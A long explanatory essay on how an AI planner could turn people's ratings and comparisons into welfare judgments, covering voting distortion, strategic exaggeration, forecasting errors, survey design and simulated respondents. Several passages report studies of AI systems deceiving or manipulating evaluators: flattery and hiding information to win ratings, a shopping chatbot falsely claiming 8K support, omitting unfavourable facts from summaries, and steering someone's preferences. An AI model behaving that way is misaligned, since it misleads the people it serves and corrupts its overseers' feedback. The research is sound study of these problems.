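No rule can do better, because some populations can't be told apart from their comparisons. At β = 5, suppose about 20% of people have a utility of 1 for option A and 0 for everything else, while the rest have 0 for A and 0.1 for every other option. The average utility is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for each other option, but every comparison splits almost exactly 50 to 50. With many options, no amount of comparison data can identify A.

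Developers usually also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Nash learning's guarantee still holds relative to the best policy within that limit, but the worst-case distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and one person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for option B and 0 for A and C. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for C, 0.1 for A and 0 for B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, B gets a higher reward than A, because the tiny group's votes make B win against C slightly more often than A does. If the starting model almost never produces C and the limit prevents training from changing that, training steers the model to B, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. If the two options in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of standard training may be unbounded.

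These bounds assume utilities between 0 and 1, the same β for everybody, and unlimited comparisons. When people answer two or more comparisons, the lower bound applies only to rules that seldom choose an option that loses to every other option. The analysis also covers only one fixed list of options at a time, so it excludes mistakes about predicted states that nobody has compared.

### Why standard training follows Borda scores

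Halpern and colleagues also set out why a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks options by Borda score, the share of comparisons each option wins against the pool:

1. The model gives each option x a reward r(x) and predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)).
2. If it predicts too few wins for x overall, raising r(x) improves the fit. If it predicts too many, lowering r(x) does. At the best fit, every option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

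$$\text{Borda}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\sigma(r(x)-r(y))\big]$$

3. The right-hand side rises with r(x), so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

Training on comparisons favours options that many people find acceptable over options that some people love and others dislike. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the rest at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, at 1 against 1.33 for the others, but training ranks them first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons while the others win 49.8%.

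A society might approve of that result. Medium summaries are worth 1 to everyone, so they also come first under the geometric mean and the worst-off rule. But Borda scores do not always protect the worst-off. If the 51 people who slightly prefer X never hesitate, X scores higher even though it leaves the other 49 with utilities of 0.1.

Shirali and colleagues find similar discrepancies in real surveys. In one, the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali's team used the answers to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third answer had the highest Borda score although it was no group's favourite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moderately changing how often each answer served as an alternative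 produced a different Borda winner.

Some developers replace the labels for each pair of options with the majority's choice before training. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. It also discards the size of each majority, and with it any information that people's hesitation gave about the strength of their preferences.

### Asking about strength

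Also asking everyone whether their preferred state is at least twice as good for them as the other can distinguish the two cases with 51 and 49 people. In the first case the 49 say yes and the 51 say no, and in the second the answers are reversed. But someone with utilities of 0.02 and 0.01 would also say yes, so the answers are useful only if people's utilities share a common scale.

Amanatidis and colleagues study how many such questions a rule needs on top of a ranking. If each person also gives a number for their top λ options, and the option with the highest total wins, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. For ten plans that is 10 with one number per person and 4 with three. A better method uses the ranking to search for cut-offs:

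1. For each person, find the last option in the ranking that is worth at least half as much as the favourite, then the last that is worth at least a quarter, and so on. Repeatedly halving the list finds each cut-off with about ten questions for a thousand options.
2. Treat each option as if it were worth the same as the cut-off option at or just below it in the ranking.
3. Choose the option with the highest total.

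If the number of questions is proportional to (log m)², where m is the number of options, the distortion stays below a constant for any m. Answers that are off by at most a constant factor do little harm. Questions of the form "is this at least d times as good as that?" work equally well if each person's utilities add up to 1. With only ten plans, though, it is simpler to ask for all ten utilities.

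In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues allow any question and count the bits in each person's answer. That paper and a follow-up by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, study the trade-off between bits and distortion. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), achieving a distortion of d with m options takes about m/d bits per person with fixed questions and m/d³ with randomised ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 options and a distortion of 5, that is about 200 bits with fixed questions and 8 with randomised ones. A complete ranking of 1,000 options contains about 8,500 bits and still leaves a worst-case distortion on the order of 30.

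One yes-or-no answer per person can be enough to estimate average welfare in a large population. Amanatidis and colleagues mention a method by Bhaskar and co-authors that uses random thresholds and whose distortion approaches 1 as the number of people grows. One way to set a threshold is to draw a number t at random between 0 and 1 and ask Carla whether she prefers the predicted state to a gamble that gives her best state with probability t and her worst state otherwise. She says yes exactly when her utility for the predicted state is above t, so the probability of a yes equals that utility. The share of people who say yes is then an unbiased estimate of average utility. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any answers between 0 and 1, so the 3,000 answers used to choose among ten plans could all be yes or no. This still assumes that people judge gambles by expected utility and that the difference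 between the worst and best states is worth the same to everyone.

Welfare functions other than a weighted sum of the groups' utilities need more than comparisons, even when people's hesitation reveals how strong their preferences are. Adding 0.2 to all of one group's utilities changes none of its choices, but it can change which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum ranks options the same way for all the utilities that fit the comparisons. This rules out ranking options by the geometric mean of the groups' utilities or by the utility of the worst-off group.

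### The gain from exaggerating

Everything so far assumes honest answers. In the village, the clinic's expected average utility is 0.60 and the road's is 0.55. Eva's expected utilities are 0.20 for the clinic and 0.65 for the road, so she prefers the road. If she reports 0 for both clinic states, the clinic's average falls to 0.56 and it still wins. If she also reports 1 for both road states, the road's average rises to 0.62 and the village repairs the road. Eva then gains 0.45 in expected utility, while the others lose a total of 0.70.

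With averaged ratings, an exaggerated answer always moves the average at least as far in the desired direction as an honest one. If everyone in the village exaggerates, Ana, Ben and Carla give the clinic 1 and the road 0, while Dan and Eva do the reverse. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the shares each plan would get in a vote. Ratings then contain no more information about the strength of preferences than comparisons do, and X beats Y by 51 to 49 again. With more than two plans, each person gives some of them 1 and the rest 0, which is approval voting.

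Exaggeration has more effect under the rules that favour the worst-off. The worst-off rule ranks the road (0.45) above the clinic (0.20). If Carla reports 0.01 for both road states, the road's welfare falls to 0.01 and the clinic wins. Any assessor can veto any plan this way, and if every plan has an assessor who vetoes it, all the plans tie.

People can also exaggerate by hiding their hesitation. Someone who slightly prefers X can choose it every time instead of 62% of the time. If everybody does this, β is effectively infinite, and the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for Nash learning becomes useless.

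### Rules under which nobody gains by lying

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences. A majority vote between two plans is strategy-proof. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, covers rules that can select any of three or more outcomes. If people may have any preferences and the rule involves no chance, the only strategy-proof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, which always follows the same person. Collecting ratings instead of rankings does not avoid this problem. Economists can restore the incentive to answer honestly by charging people for the effect of their answers on others, but this requires measuring utilities in money.

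A random dictatorship is a fairer rule, which draws one person by chance and adopts that person's favourite. Nobody can gain by lying, because the person drawn gets whatever they named. In the village it chooses the clinic with probability 0.6, for an expected average utility of 0.58 instead of 0.60. In the first case with 51 and 49 people, it gives an expected 0.52, which is better than the 0.36 from a vote but well below the best possible 0.70. The loss can be much larger when there are many options. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) cites a proof that, when everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, the distortion of any strategy-proof rule grows at least as fast as m^(2/3), where m is the number of options, so a thousand times as many options make that lower bound a hundred times as high.

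Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain a wider choice of rules by restricting the preferences people can have. They study an AI that makes many separate decisions, and they treat a person's welfare as the sum of what each decision is worth to that person. The AI can then hold a vote on each decision. Because only the direction of a vote counts, nobody gains by exaggerating, and voting honestly on each decision is best for the voter's total welfare. The AI can use any voting rule in which extra support never hurts an option and unanimous support always wins. The random dictatorship has the same expected effect as one of these rules, and developers can reproduce that effect with a single model that gives random answers.

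Standard preference training also belongs to this family when labellers never hesitate and the training questions match those the AI will face. It resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly labellers prefer an answer. If honest labellers do hesitate, it loses this protection, because a labeller gains by always choosing the answer they prefer.

Voting on each decision separately fails if decisions interact. Ana values a clinic only if it has a doctor, so she has no clear honest vote on the clinic alone. The rules also don't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion of every random dictatorship is unbounded in the worst case, which occurs when a few people care intensely about something that a large majority weakly opposes.

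They found no such pattern in four datasets of human choices, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In these datasets, the random dictatorship rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. But some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot responses were worse off under this rule than if the AI had answered at random. Taxes and public spending may divide people more than any of these subjects.

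Medians also resist exaggeration. Suppose five people want tax rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 60%, and each is happier the closer the rate is to their own. The average is 34%, and the last person can raise it to 42% by asking for 100%. The median stays at 30%. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this idea by fitting a separate reward model to each labeller's comparisons and using the median of the models, so labellers gain almost nothing by lying. The paper also proves that any fully strategy-proof method, meaning one where lying never helps, can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of labellers. The median method is only approximately strategy-proof, and it avoids this loss as the number of labellers and the amount of data grow, if the data cover the relevant options well enough.

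### Incentives in a small panel

One person's answers matter more in a panel of 1,000 than in a vote of 10 million. Suppose Carla's honest ratings favour the clinic by 0.2, and she exaggerates the difference to 1. In the panel, this moves the difference between the two plans' averages by 0.0008. If she thinks the difference between the averages is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, her exaggeration has a 1 in 500 chance of deciding the result. If all 10 million people answered, the chance would be 1 in 5 million.

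A small panel therefore makes the expected gain from lying 10,000 times larger for its members, but the gain is still tiny. With a 1 in 500 chance of changing the decision and a difference of 0.2 between the plans, it is 0.0004 on the utility scale. Many people may prefer to be honest when they would gain so little by lying. The gain is larger for members of a standing panel, whose answers affect many decisions.

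Outsiders have a stronger incentive. To move the difference between two plans by 0.05, a company or party would have to persuade about 63 of the 1,000 panel members to exaggerate as much as Carla does. If the whole country gave ratings, it would have to persuade 625,000 people. The government can make this harder by drawing a new panel for each decision and keeping the names secret until everyone has answered. It can also ask each person about only one predicted state, without naming the alternatives, so that they cannot always tell whether a higher or a lower rating would help.

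## Whether people can judge a state that has not happened

An honest answer can still be mistaken. Carla may sincerely give the fully staffed clinic a utility of 0.8 and then find after a year that it has hardly changed her life. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's panel judges only states that have not happened, so mistakes like this could affect every answer the AI receives. But whether Carla was mistaken depends on what her number was meant to measure.

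### Predicted, decision and experienced utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes several meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is while it lasts, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Predicted utility is what the person believes the experience will be like.

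In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

People with normal memories can make similar mistakes. In an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before it. The half given the extra minute later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did. Remembered pain roughly follows the average of the worst moment and the last one. If the pain is 8 out of 10 at its worst and also at the end, that average is 8. Adding a minute at 4 lowers it to 6, although the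 patient has suffered more in total. Since people generally choose to repeat whichever episode they remember as better, they can end up choosing the more painful one.

A case can be made for using any of the three in a welfare function:

- **Experienced utility.** People have to live in a state, so what it is like to live there seems to be what matters. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore this option for economic appraisal. They argue that people's forecasts are systematically wrong because people underestimate how far they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.
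- **Decision utility.** People want things for reasons other than how they will feel. Someone may want a coastline to stay wild without ever intending to visit it. Using decision utility respects such wishes and leaves people in charge of what counts as a good life for them.
- **Predicted utility.** It is the only direct report of experience that people can give before the government acts. Its usefulness depends entirely on its accuracy.

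Experienced utility also raises the question of how to add up moments. Kahneman and colleagues give every moment equal weight, while Berdoz and Wattenhofer give later years less weight. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with equal weights and with the assumption that moments contribute separately to the total. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where someone has already judged that experience is the right criterion.

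Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe people as looking inward at their levels of satisfaction and preferring the state where satisfaction is higher. On that description the three utilities coincide, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer do not have to choose among them. In practice, the wording of the question determines which one the panel reports. Panel members report predicted utility when asked "How would you feel after five years in this state?" and decision utility when asked "Would you choose this state over the present one?" The second question fits Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition better, because they derive utility from preferences. Forecasts of feeling still matter, because people base many of their choices on them.

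### Forecasts of feeling

Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and other psychologists have found that people often overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect their feelings. They call this the impact bias. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people overestimate how long they will suffer after a break-up, how happy a higher income will make them and how much they will enjoy a holiday. When they imagine the holiday, they picture the sunset over the beach but not the sunburn. They also do not foresee how quickly they will adapt to events. *Time heals all wounds?* notes that people keep overestimating even after similar events have affected them less than they expected, so experience does not reliably correct the bias.

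Part of the error may come from how researchers ask. Suppose a voter predicts how unhappy she will be if her candidate loses. A month after the defeat, a researcher asks how happy she is in general, and she answers with her whole life in mind. Her forecast looks exaggerated, even if she is as unhappy about the election as she predicted. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that this mismatch makes the error look larger than it is, and that people predict the intensity of their feelings about an event fairly well.

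Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradict their claim, classified studies badly, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Studies since then have not shown a single pattern. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* describes the findings as inconsistent, with overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts.

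Even if Levine and colleagues are right, their defence is of limited use to a government. The welfare function depends on how good people's lives are in a state, which is closer to how they feel in general than to how they feel about the event that produced the state. A budget's effects also last for years, and Levine and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how long feelings last.

An AI that only ranks plans can tolerate some exaggeration. If people overestimate every gain and loss by half, the ranking by average utility stays the same. The ranking can change when people adapt to some effects more than others. Suppose one plan raises incomes and another treats chronic pain. The panel expects a gain in utility of 0.20 from the first and 0.15 from the second, but after five years the gains are 0.05 and 0.12. Judged by experience, the panel ranked the plans in the wrong order. The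 Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, a review for donors and policymakers, argues that such errors are likely. It says people are most likely to undervalue mental illness and chronic pain, because these problems are hard to adapt to and hard to imagine.

The same issue affects the EQ-5D value sets, in which members of the public rate illnesses that most of them have never had. If they overlook adaptation, they will rate a long-term disability as worse than the people living with it do. They may also rate depression or chronic pain as less bad than patients do. Patients know the experience better, but a patient who has lost the ability to walk may report a high utility partly because she no longer wants the things she used to do on foot.

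### The Deepwater Horizon survey

Asking people to choose, instead of to forecast a feeling, carries a different risk called hypothetical bias, which is the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they actually pay. Economists tried to limit this bias in one of the most careful surveys of how a population values a described state.

In 2010 an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig caused the largest maritime oil spill in US history. To estimate the damage to nature, a team working for the public trustees of the Gulf of Mexico's natural resources interviewed 3,656 randomly selected American adults at home in 2013 and 2014. The weighted response rate was 48%. Interviewers described the Gulf before the spill, the cause of the spill and the harm it did. They said another spill would happen within 15 years unless the government paid for a prevention programme. They then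 asked people to vote for or against the programme, which would cost each household a stated one-time tax.

The tax and the description were both assigned at random. One description listed oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other added harms that scientists had established later, to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles.

| Tax per household | Votes in favour, shorter list | Votes in favour, longer list |
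|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Each vote reveals only whether the programme is worth at least the stated tax to that household. This is enough for a cautious estimate of the average. If F(t) is the share in favour at tax t, and t₁ to t₅ are the five amounts, then the average value is at least

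$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}t_j\,\big(F(t_j)-F(t_{j+1})\big),\qquad F(t_6)=0$$

The formula values the programme at exactly $65 for people who would pay $65 but not $135. With the longer list, the percentages in the table give about $152 per household. The team estimated $153, with a standard error of about $7. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion, the figure Kiderra (2017) reported in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*. The shorter list gave $136 per household.

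The team spent more than three years developing the survey, and took several precautions against careless or insincere answers:

- A letter from the US Department of Commerce told households that the study mattered for policy.
- Interviewers explained that the government had not yet decided on the programme and would need new tax revenue to pay for it.
- Each person voted once, on one programme at one price. If people believe that the vote may count and that everyone will have to pay, honesty is their best strategy.
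- The team checked that support fell as the tax rose and grew when the programme prevented more harm. Both held.
- A follow-up questionnaire went to households where nobody had completed an interview, and 1,492 replied.

These checks can reveal answers that make no sense but not a general tendency to say yes, because nobody had to pay. The estimate is most sensitive to the people who accepted the highest tax, who account for about $122 of the $153. If a quarter of them would have refused a real bill of $435 but paid $265, the average would fall by about $12.

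Economists also dispute how much answers should change with the size of the harm. The longer list raised the estimate by only $17, or 12.5%. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) argue in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that critics who called a similar effect in an earlier survey too small had misread the study. It is hard to say how much the extra harm should raise the estimate without already knowing people's values.

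The effort such care takes may matter more for an AI than these disputes. The team needed over three years to describe one possible future in two versions. Even the least demanding design for choosing among ten budgets shows 3,000 separately drawn predicted states to 3,000 people, which is too many descriptions for anyone to test this way.

### Two true descriptions of one state

No assessor can take in a full description of a country, so someone has to choose what to include. Suppose that under the hospital plan waiting times fall from 20 weeks to 8, groceries cost 6% more, and 40 rural clinics close. An assessor gives the present state a utility of 0.50. For her, the shorter waits add 0.25, the higher prices subtract 0.10, and the closures subtract 0.20, so she gives the predicted state 0.45 and prefers the present one.

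Suppose she reads a true summary of the plan and assumes that anything it omits stays the same. If the summary mentions the waits and the prices, she answers 0.65, which puts the plan above the present state, but if it mentions the closures and the prices, she answers 0.20, which puts the plan below it.

The Deepwater Horizon votes suggest that this can happen with real people. Both lists of harm accurately described the same spill. If support falls in a straight line between $15 and $65, a $40 tax would pass with about 53% of the vote with the longer list and fail with about 48% with the shorter one.

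Whoever writes the summaries can therefore influence the ranking. The risk is greater if the AI writes them and is trained to get high ratings, since leaving out the rural clinics would then raise its reward. Chatbot training already creates an incentive of this kind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) warns that such training may lead a model to win annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Theoretical work by Lang and co-authors, cited in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a model can learn to deceive when the people giving feedback cannot fully observe what it does.

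A government could have two independent teams summarise the same predicted states, then show each version to a random half of the panel. If both halves rank the plans the same way, the choice of facts probably matters little. If they don't, enlarging the panel won't help, and the government needs to find out which omitted fact caused the disagreement.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Some errors disappear when people judge an outcome instead of a promise. Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three models have it. Evaluators usually rate the conversation as soon as it ends, when the customer doesn't yet know whether the chatbot told the truth, so it can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K.

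The alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step. After the customer decides, a world model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that outcome. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

$$V_{\text{before}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[u(s)],\qquad V_{\text{after}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\hat p}[u(s)]$$

where u is the customer's utility, z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, b is what the customer then believes about the outcome s, and p̂ is the world model's prediction. The chatbot can raise the first value by changing the customer's beliefs. It cannot raise the second that way, provided that the conversation does not influence the world model's prediction.

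Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and assigned half to each chatbot. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
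| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, although following the advice of one of them left the average customer worse off than buying nothing. An immediate rating can therefore reveal little about how advice turns out. This favours Berdoz and Wattenhofer's decision to have people judge predicted states. A panel that judged the plans themselves would be like a customer who has heard the sales talk but doesn't know how the purchase will turn out.

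The experiment provides less evidence about whether people judge simulated outcomes well. During training, a language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. People took part only at the end, when they learned a simple fact about a product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real situations with many stages and complex causes may need more elaborate simulations.

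The simulator's errors affect the feedback even when people judge each outcome carefully, just as an inaccurate world model distorts the estimates in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to create such errors, but that would no longer be true if developers trained the world model itself to produce states that the panel likes.

### When the action changes what people want

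A person could foresee a state perfectly and still judge it differently once it arrived, because living in it had changed her preferences. Berdoz and Wattenhofer rule this out by assuming that utility functions stay constant. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption and let an action change both the state of the world and a person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how she evaluates everything else.

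Someone then has to decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Suppose a city can keep cars in its centre or ban them. By today's preferences, the average utility of a year is 0.6 with cars and 0.4 without. After a year without cars, people's preferences change, and the figures become 0.3 with cars and 0.8 without. Keeping cars leaves preferences as they are. Over ten years without discounting, the eight rules give these results:

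| Rule | Which preferences judge each year | Keep cars | Ban cars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The ones people have that year | 6.0 | 7.6 | Ban |
| Final | The ones people have at the end | 6.0 | 8.0 | Ban |
| Initial | Today's | 6.0 | 4.0 | Keep |
| Natural shifts | The ones people would have if the AI did nothing | 6.0 | 4.0 | Keep |
| Constrained real-time | That year's, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | 6.0 | Not allowed | Keep |
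| Myopic | Today's, for the next year only | 0.6 | 0.4 | Keep |
| Privileged | One set that someone has declared correct | 6.0 or 3.0 | 4.0 or 8.0 | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set people could come to have must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing | Allowed | Not allowed | Keep |

Many people would say that the ban is an improvement that residents cannot yet appreciate. If the ban were replaced with daily broadcasts praising the government, which people disliked at first and loved after a year, most would call it manipulation, even though the numbers and the eight results could be exactly the same. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

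Each rule also has its own weakness. In the paper's example for the real-time rule, an AI can turn a person named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure to conspiracy content is worth −100 by his original preferences, but each later exposure is worth 100 by his new ones, so converting him is the best policy over a horizon of three steps or more. The final rule is even more permissive, because it ignores what Bob wanted at the start.

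Using people's current preferences avoids directly rewarding the AI for changing their minds, but it can still lead to bad outcomes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

The rule of unambiguous desirability looks the safest. Carroll and colleagues combine it with a requirement that no other policy is better for some preferences and worse for none. It still permits influence that every possible version of a person would welcome. But doing nothing may be the only policy that passes, which becomes much more likely when a plan has to satisfy every possible version of 10 million people.

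In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's procedure, people who answer by their present preferences are following the initial rule. The AI would then preserve whichever arrangement it started with, even if it asked a new panel each year, a result Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. While the city has cars, every panel prefers to keep them, by 0.6 to 0.4, but if the centre were already free of cars, every panel would prefer that, by 0.8 to 0.3.

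A government could at least detect the problem by also asking people in cities that have already banned cars to rank the plans. If their ranking matches the local panel's, the change in preferences probably makes no difference. If the rankings differ, choosing a rule is a political decision, which surveying more people would not settle. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best policy will work, but they note that people generally help each other acceptably without one.

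### Deliberation before answering

Letting assessors study and discuss the predicted states first is one remedy for hasty or ill-informed answers. This should help most with the description problem. A member from a rural area can ask what happens to the clinics, and someone who lives with chronic pain can tell the others what they would fail to imagine. Discussion may also draw attention to the everyday details that people leave out when they forecast their feelings. It is less likely to help them foresee how they would adapt, since even their own past experience often doesn't.

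The Deepwater Horizon survey offers some evidence on the first step, giving people more facts. Support was between 2 and 6 percentage points higher among people who heard the longer list of harms, depending on the tax. The lists were assigned at random, so the extra facts plausibly caused the difference. But respondents answered alone, so the result does not show what discussion would add.

A week of expert evidence and debate may also mean that even a random panel no longer answers as the rest of the public would. Its answers then estimate what the public would think if everyone had gone through the same process, rather than what the public thinks now.

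The formulas for panel size also assume that one member's answer does not depend on who else is in the room. If n people talk in groups of m, and the answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the panel is only about as precise as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

people who answer alone. For 720 people in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, that is about 257. An assembly of 100 that deliberates as a single group would be worth about five. A different chair or a persuasive member could have moved the whole assembly's answer, and a single assembly cannot show how far.

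To measure the effect of discussion, a government could randomly assign part of the panel to many small discussion groups and have the rest answer without discussion. If both parts rank the plans alike, the government can use either result. If they don't, it has to decide whether informed preferences should override the ones most people hold. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, preferring the deliberators' answers amounts to choosing a privileged set of preferences. That choice is easier to justify if the deliberators changed their minds because of a fact the summary had left out than if they had only a persuasive speaker in common.

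## Using language models to predict people's answers

Careful descriptions, large panels and discussion groups all take up people's time, and even the least demanding design needs 3,000 answers for one choice among ten plans. A language model could predict those answers. Someone gives it a description of a person and a predicted state, then asks how that person would rate the state, or which of two states the person would prefer. Repeating this with a set of descriptions that matches the population produces a welfare estimate without surveying anyone.

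The language model is given a description of a person, which can be a few census traits, answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of a long interview. Researchers call the simulation a digital twin if it imitates one particular person, and a simulated respondent if it represents a type of person.

Language models are attractive for this task because they are fast. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model, sold by a company Imam founded, that takes about 0.3 seconds on a high-memory laptop to predict how one population group's answers to a question divide. At that rate, predicting twenty groups' answers about 1,000 states takes under two hours, while a single assessor needs nearly 17 hours to judge the same states. No computer could work through the 10^754 states that the planner's guarantee requires, so the realistic use is to judge thousands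 or millions of states one year ahead, or under fixed programmes.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used simulated people to change a language model's preferences. They had found that large models' choices between outcomes fit a consistent utility function, and that some of the values it implied were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika's team wanted to replace such values with those of a citizens' assembly, and they simulated the assembly with another model:

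1. They took 373 short descriptions of outcomes and formed 12,746 pairs. The outcomes listed in the paper range from a 10% fall in global poverty to receiving a kayak.
2. For each pair, they drew six profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. A profile gave a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then made each person a Democrat or a Republican at random, with equal chances.
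3. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, cast a vote for each profile. If four of the six votes favoured outcome x over outcome y, the target for that pair was 4/6.
4. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 of the pairs to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its vote share.
5. They tested the smaller model on the other 2,550 pairs.

With p as the vote share for x, and P(x) and P(y) as the smaller model's probabilities of choosing each outcome, training reduced

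$$-p\ln P(x)-(1-p)\ln P(y)$$

which is smallest when P(x) equals p. A second term kept the model's internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values, to preserve its other abilities.

The smaller model agreed with the majority of simulated votes on 73.2% of the test pairs before training and 90.6% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues also report that its political bias visibly shrank on a plot comparing models with politicians whose views Llama 3.3 70B had simulated. When answering open-ended questions, the model named the option it valued most 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training.

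The 90.6% measures agreement with Llama 3.3 70B. No real citizens voted on the pairs, so the experiment shows that a model can be trained to reproduce a set of vote shares, but not whether Americans would have voted that way.

Parts of the design give reasons to doubt it. Each simulated person's party was assigned at random, so party had no relation to ethnicity, state or income, unlike in the real electorate, and there were no independents. The instructions also differed by party. Simulated Democrats were told not to assume far-left views, while simulated Republicans were told "do not assume moderate ideologies". Six votes are also very few, even if each is perfectly realistic. When 60% of the population prefers x, six people chosen at random will produce a majority for y about 18% of the time and a tie about 28% of the time.

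The simulated citizens also never discussed anything, although discussion is the main difference between an assembly and a poll.

### Tests against real answers

Predicting a population's average utility, the spread of utilities and each person's utility are separate tasks. In the earlier example of the medical records database, half the country has a utility of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone gets the average right, but it misses the disagreement and doesn't show who would lose. The average alone is enough only when q = 1.

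Many tests of simulated respondents use questions whose results were already public, so a model may be repeating results from its training text. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering their predictions before that year's Baltimore Area Survey began. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, including each person's answers to 258 questions, and had it answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. A new sample of 1,161 residents then answered the same 22 questions.

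That design cannot compare predictions with the same individuals' answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people and 164 measured outcomes. Each person's "digital twin" was GPT-4.1 given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known earlier test. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a model then used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. According to Peng and colleagues, the model in the first version was 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. A revised version of the paper uses the much newer Claude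 Opus 5.5 and also tests other kinds of description. Its participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so there is little reason to expect a model to do much better.

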